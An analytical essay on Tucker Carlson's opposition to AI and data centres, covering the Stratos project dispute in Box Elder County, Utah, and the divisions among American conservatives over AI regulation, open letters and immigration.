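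The opponents sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation anyway. FOX 13, a Salt Lake City television station, reports that O'Leary had received a demand letter before he changed his account. He still said that China spreads misinformation about data centres, but added that this was "not Utah specific". His conduct is fair evidence of how far people in Box Elder County could rely on what he told them. It doesn't show what happens inside AI laboratories, because he builds data centres and doesn't train models.

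### Consent in Box Elder County

Carlson told O'Leary that he was "gaming a system" and living on corporate welfare. When O'Leary complained about the residents' opposition, Carlson replied that a developer who takes tax subsidies has to answer to the people who provide them, according to Deseret News (2026). His point about accountability holds up against the usual defence of such subsidies, which is that a county gives up nothing by discounting taxes on a project that would otherwise go elsewhere. The county may lose no money, but residents would still have to live beside the project.

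In October he went further and said, "No one is even pretending data centers are going to improve your life." O'Leary had claimed they would five months earlier on his own programme, when he promised 2,000 permanent jobs. Carlson is much more convincing about how the project was approved.

When Stratos became public in the spring of 2026, Box Elder County had no rules for data centres, and much of its land had no zoning. The Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that promotes projects with a military element, supported the developers. In May, county commissioners approved two resolutions that let the plans go ahead. Opponents petitioned for a November referendum on the resolutions, but the county refused.

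The dispute went to court, where much of it depends on the meaning of two words. Banta (2026), in *A fight over one word*, explains that the judge must consider whether the county's approval is "irrevocable" under state law and whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative". The second word matters because American voters can generally overturn a new law by referendum, but not a decision that applies an existing one. Opponents of a project this large may therefore lose their vote because of how the law classifies the approval. Utah's governor has called the process "not good", according to The BL:UF's *A Private Data Center Got Labeled a Military Project*.

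Public pressure affected both the project and local politics. In June O'Leary agreed to cut the site by 20,000 acres after the president of the state Senate demanded a much smaller footprint (Harris, *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center*, 2026). He also admitted that he had "screwed up" the launch and should have dealt with environmental concerns from the start (East Idaho News, *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ initial rollout*, 2026). Two of the three commissioners, Lee Perry and Boyd Bingham, lost their Republican primaries that month, partly because of the row over Stratos.

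On 2 December the commissioners banned data centres that need at least 10 megawatts of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year from the unincorporated parts of the county. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The ban does not apply to Stratos, but KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* quotes Perry as saying that future developers "won't be able to just circumvent the system".

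The residents of Box Elder County removed two officials and got a law against future projects like Stratos, but they have not had a vote on Stratos itself. Carlson's complaint about consent fits that record well, but his October question, "How about I overthrow the government now?", does not, because these voters replaced most of their county government by ordinary means in a few months.

Stratos is still going ahead slowly. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported in October that three lawsuits were pending. Paul Palandjian, chief executive of O'Leary's development company, said the project was not on hold and that engineers were designing its gas supply and power plants.

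### Electricity, land and water

Carlson argued that Stratos would use a lot of electricity for few jobs by comparing it with Boeing's aircraft factory in Everett, Washington. He said the factory used "a quarter of a gigawatt every year", or 258 million kilowatts. But 258 million kilowatts is 258 gigawatts, about a thousand times as much. "Every year" is also a mistake, because a gigawatt already measures the rate of energy use. He most likely meant 258 million kilowatt-hours a year. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour.

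Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 258 million kilowatt-hours is an average draw of about 29 megawatts. A 9 GW site running at full capacity would draw about 300 times as much. Taking the quarter of a gigawatt literally gives a ratio of only 36, so Carlson's slip understated his own case by a factor of about eight.

Carlson overstated his case on jobs by setting O'Leary's figure of 2,000 permanent jobs against the site's full 9 GW, when it covered only the first phase of 1.5 GW. If staffing grew in proportion, the finished site would employ 12,000 people, though a larger data centre may not need proportionally more staff. The comparison is still striking with both mistakes corrected, because the first phase alone could draw about 50 times as much power as Boeing's Everett factory, which employs roughly 30,000 people.

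However, the number of jobs on site is a poor measure of a data centre's worth. A power station also employs few people, but the electricity it produces is still valuable. Most of a data centre's benefit goes to the people and companies that use its computing. This is less comforting for residents of Box Elder County, because those users may live anywhere, while the gas turbines are in the Hansel Valley.

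Carlson also told his audience, as that day's news, that Lake Tahoe was losing its electricity because of data centres. Carollo (2026) had reported the story for CalMatters on 20 March, in *Lake Tahoe isn’t sure where it’s power will come from*. NV Energy, the Nevada utility that has long supplied the California side of the lake, will stop doing so in 2027 and has said that data centres are causing "unprecedented" demand. The company expects its load to more than double by 2046, according to Zoltek (2026), in *Nevada’s 'unprecedented' data center boom comes with a massive power bill*.

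Carlson had the gist right, but Tahoe still has power. Liberty, the local utility, has to replace NV Energy as the supplier for its 46,000 customers, and bidding for the contract had closed by early December, as Peterson (2026) reports in *Competitive bidding window for new Liberty energy supplier has closed*. Higher bills are a more realistic fear than losing power. Rising demand from data centres is plausibly part of the reason for the change of supplier, but that doesn't prove NV Energy would otherwise have kept Tahoe as a customer.

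Regulators can deal with part of this problem through prices. Microsoft has proposed that very large users in Nevada pay for infrastructure built specifically for them, so that households do not (Wilden, 2026, *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*). Stratos would avoid much of the problem by burning natural gas in its own power plants, at least at first. That would keep Utah households from competing with it for grid electricity, but it would bring the pollution to the valley.

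Water is the main dispute still open in Utah. Palandjian says the finished site will consume less than 900,000 gallons a day on average, or about 1,000 acre-feet a year. That would supply about 3,000 typical American households, which each use roughly 300 gallons a day. The amount is modest for a $100 billion project, but it is a hundred times what the county will now allow any other data centre to use. More than 900 people and groups have filed formal protests asking the Utah State Engineer to refuse the water rights (Winslow, 2026, *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?*).

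## Where does he stand among the American right's camps on AI?

Carlson belongs with the right-populists, who see politics as a conflict between ordinary citizens and business and political elites, and who mostly want to slow or regulate AI. President Trump sides with the tech right, the investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast with little regulation. The right was similarly divided in Box Elder County, which votes heavily Republican, where the fight over Stratos set conservative voters against a developer popular with Trump's supporters.

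### The critics

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, does most of the populists' organising. He has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best-known Republican critic in Congress. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to have their most advanced systems federally evaluated before release.

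The broadcasters are angrier and less specific. Media Matters is left-leaning, but its *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* gives a date and programme for each remark it quotes. Megyn Kelly, a former Fox News presenter, said in May 2026 that she was "very worried about AI" and that too few people were discussing the "existential threat". Candace Owens, a podcaster, told listeners to "cause an uproar" over data centres planned near them. Alex Jones, a veteran conspiracy theorist, said that "globalists" were using AI to replace people and that data centres were "stealing almost all the water", which is false.

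### The case for building

Trump defends data centres on economic grounds. *President Trump Highlights Importance of Data Centers* (Sundance, 2026) reproduces a July post in which he called the taxes and jobs they bring "LIQUID GOLD" and said that they must pay for their own water and power. In August he wrote that communities that refused them would end up "backwards and poor", and urged people to "let Data Reign". Axios noted in *Let data reign* (2026) that this drew rare frustration from his own followers.

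David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, has been the tech right's main voice in Washington. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that would suit it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Joe Rogan in May 2026 that a data centre was "the most benign thing you could ever build". The same month, the Fox News host Greg Gutfeld said AI would create as many jobs as it destroyed.

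Rivalry with China is the supporters' best argument. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, warned that China could use advanced AI to hack American banks and water plants. Stopping construction in Utah would not stop it in China, and defenders may need AI as good as the attackers'. Matt Walsh, a host at The Daily Wire, asked "what good is it to win the race?" if the winner impoverishes millions of people and gives officials new surveillance tools. Walsh's question about the aim of the race is fair, but it doesn't address the threat of Chinese hacking.

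Ben Shapiro argues that AI will lower prices by making workers more productive. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, said in May that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" that AI had raised the profit margins of America's largest companies. Both could be right, since competition might force companies to pass the savings on to customers instead of shareholders.

Shapiro also dismissed worries about water by pointing to how much almonds use. He has a point nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, whereas California's almond orchards need more than a trillion gallons a year. But a new data centre could still strain the water supply in a dry valley where residents share a single aquifer with it.

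Glenn Beck, the founder of the conservative network TheBlaze, doesn't fit either camp. He has signed a call to ban superintelligence, yet in June 2026 he told listeners that anyone simply against data centres was wrong. He asked how they would like their grandchildren "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". His two positions are compatible, because a country could use data centres for ordinary AI and ban training superintelligence in them. Someone would have to enforce that ban, since the same chips can be used for both. A resident can also oppose a noisy data centre without having any view on superintelligence.

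### The open letters

In October 2025, Beck signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public demanded it and science had found a safe way to proceed, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Bannon signed too, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures.

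The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was broader and vaguer. Its priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", and its backers include labour unions and a conservative think tank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bannon and Beck signed it alongside the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, a former senior adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Some of America’s biggest ideological enemies just signed the same AI declaration*.

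In May 2026 more than 60 Trump supporters wrote to him asking for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. They compared this to the controls on nuclear materials and aircraft. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes the letter. Humans First, a conservative campaign group, organised it. The signers included Bannon and around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

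Some Trump allies suspect that Humans First is a front for wealthy donors. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the campaign's origins partly to effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long paid for work on AI risk. This is reason to doubt how spontaneous the campaign was, although Bannon had been warning about AI for more than a year. It doesn't affect whether testing is a good idea.

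The signers got little of what they asked for. On 21 May Trump dropped plans to sign a milder order on voluntary controls, reportedly after a call from Sacks. On 2 June he signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models to check for cybersecurity risks. The order gave officials no power to refuse approval.

Press reports on all three documents name Bannon, but none mentions Carlson. Carlson probably signed none of them, though it is hard to be certain because one list has 65,000 names. In the May letter, loyal allies appealed to a president whom Carlson had already disowned.

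### What is distinctive about Carlson

Carlson shares most of his complaints with the other populists. Walsh, for example, also rejects the China-race argument and fears surveillance. Carlson's religious objection, that God made people distinct and no machine can succeed them, also has many sympathisers. Fortune (2026) reports that many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god". Carlson has also broken with Trump, and told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had not spoken to him since the Iran war began. Former Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Representative Thomas Massie have broken with Trump too, whereas Bannon still tries to change Trump's mind.

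His most distinctive argument is that job losses from AI are a reason to end immigration. In the same interview, published in July 2026, he said he was for "ending all immigration today", and asked how anyone could justify immigration when half of white-collar jobs were disappearing because of AI. He said the country already had no idea what to do with the Americans who would lose their jobs. He argued that new arrivals would need work that did not exist, and that nobody could say who would pay for their healthcare and schooling.

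Executives had made similar predictions. In 2025 Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned more narrowly that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Carlson spoke as though losses on Farley's scale were already happening, which they are not.

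Even if Farley is right, Carlson's conclusion is too broad, because many immigrants build houses, pick crops or care for old people, and AI does little of that work. Carlson could answer that laid-off office workers will need those jobs and that new immigrants would hold down the pay. His argument is stronger when applied to skilled-worker visas, since foreign programmers compete for some of the jobs most exposed to AI. An economy in which machines did half the office work might well produce more than today's, and the government could then pay for schools and hospitals if it taxed the machines' owners.

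Carlson also wants Americans to have more children, who will need jobs as well. He had claimed to be making an economic argument, and it would become an argument about loyalty if he replied that a country owes a future to its own children but not to foreigners. He opposed immigration long before chatbots existed, so AI has given him another reason for a position he already held.

He made the case more carefully on 5 August, when he called for halting immigration until the effects of AI become clearer. That precaution doesn't depend on the figure of one half. But he didn't say how to judge when the effects were clear enough, so the halt could last indefinitely.

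### The third party

Carlson made that proposal in a 90-minute livestream, where he listed ten things America should be, from "fair" to "united". He did not launch the third party he had promised to help build, and called the list a basis for "whatever comes next", according to Axios' *Tucker Carlson unveils 10-point manifesto amid third-party speculation* (2026).

None of the ten points is specifically about AI. Under "decent" he asked people to put one another's needs before those of "systems, or machines, or abstract concepts", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tucker Carlson pitches 10-point vision for third-party movement* (2026). Under "productive" he wanted more farming and manufacturing and less investment in surveillance. He also attacked data centres and Flock's cameras, and complained that America's "fruited plain" had become a place to build data centres and windmills, according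 to The Bulwark's *Tucker 2028?*. He offered no policy on testing models or on superintelligence. Carlson had not launched the party, so it had no position on AI.

Joe Kent, who had resigned as Trump's counterterrorism chief over the Iran war, said that he and other guests at Carlson's house had urged Carlson to run for president. The White House called the group an "embarrassing collection of mostly whiny turncoats". In *Tucker Carlson Lays Out Manifesto* (Lee, 2026), political scientists said that a third party would struggle to win seats and would be more likely to push the Republicans to adopt parts of its programme. AI would be a promising issue for such pressure because Republicans already disagree about it.

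### Carlson and Bernie Sanders

Carlson's conservative opponents say he has drifted to the left. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire compares his attacks on a "corrupt oligarchy" to those of Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. The comparison holds on AI, where both men say that billionaires will take the gains while workers lose their livelihoods, and both oppose building data centres. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national moratorium on new ones. In October 2025 his committee staff had used ChatGPT to help estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

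Sanders and Carlson differ over what to do next. Sanders has proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Carlson has no comparable plan for sharing the gains. He objects to government cheques, but the shorter week should appeal to him because people would still be working for their money. Ending immigration, though, would be hard to sell to most of Sanders's supporters.

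### Has he changed anything?

Carlson told the Columbia Journalism Review that what counts is "the ability to affect outcomes", and that he had "no demonstrated ability to do that". He was thinking of the Iran war, but there is little sign that he has had more effect on AI.

Most Americans agree with him about data centres. Gallup found that 71 per cent opposed building them in their own area, according to Media Matters' *Data center fight forced right-wing media to cover environmental justice*. On AI itself, the Future of Life Institute reported in May 2026 that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, and testing is easy to support when a pollster mentions no downsides, but the margin is large.

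Opposition to data centres was already strong before Carlson took it up at length in May. Opponents had stalled or blocked at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that political scientists and organisers attribute the backlash to local grievances such as electricity bills, noise and tax breaks.

By August, Republican politicians were under pressure over data centres. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that AI companies had "basically dug their own grave", according to *Texas Governor Suddenly Turns on Data Centers as Backlash Grows* (Tangermann, 2026). The Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around" the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Its memo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggested that voters might prefer a Republican who would allow data centres only after a local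 vote and only if they paid for their own utilities. Requiring a local vote is close to what Carlson wants on consent, but the committee was responding to attacks by Husted's Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown.

In September, Fox News hosts tried to calm their viewers' anger over AI. *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) names Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain. Salon, which published it, leans left, but the hosts would have had little reason to push back if conservatives were content with AI. Decoding Fox News (2026), a newsletter hostile to the network, thought in *Fox News* that the hosts were reacting to warnings from AI experts. It did not cite Carlson as a cause.

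Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Landymore (2026), in *The Tech Industry Went All in on Trump*, argued that the result left the industry exposed because it had tied itself to an unpopular president. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The election did not test Carlson's influence, because he had renounced the Republicans and had no party of his own on the ballot.

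Carlson's large audience is weak evidence that he persuades people. A New York Times/Siena poll found that nearly 60 per cent of the Republicans and Trump voters who viewed him very favourably wanted the party's next presidential nominee to take it in a new direction. He may have made them discontented, or they may have sought him out because they already were. No evidence has come to light that would help to separate these explanations, such as a survey of the same people before and after they started watching him, or a legislator crediting him with a bill.

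Carlson may also have made it easier for Republicans to oppose a local data centre without sounding like Democrats. Fox personalities have blamed "far-left activists" and China for the opposition to data centres (Berger, *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition*), but that explanation is harder to believe when Carlson and Bannon are among the opponents.
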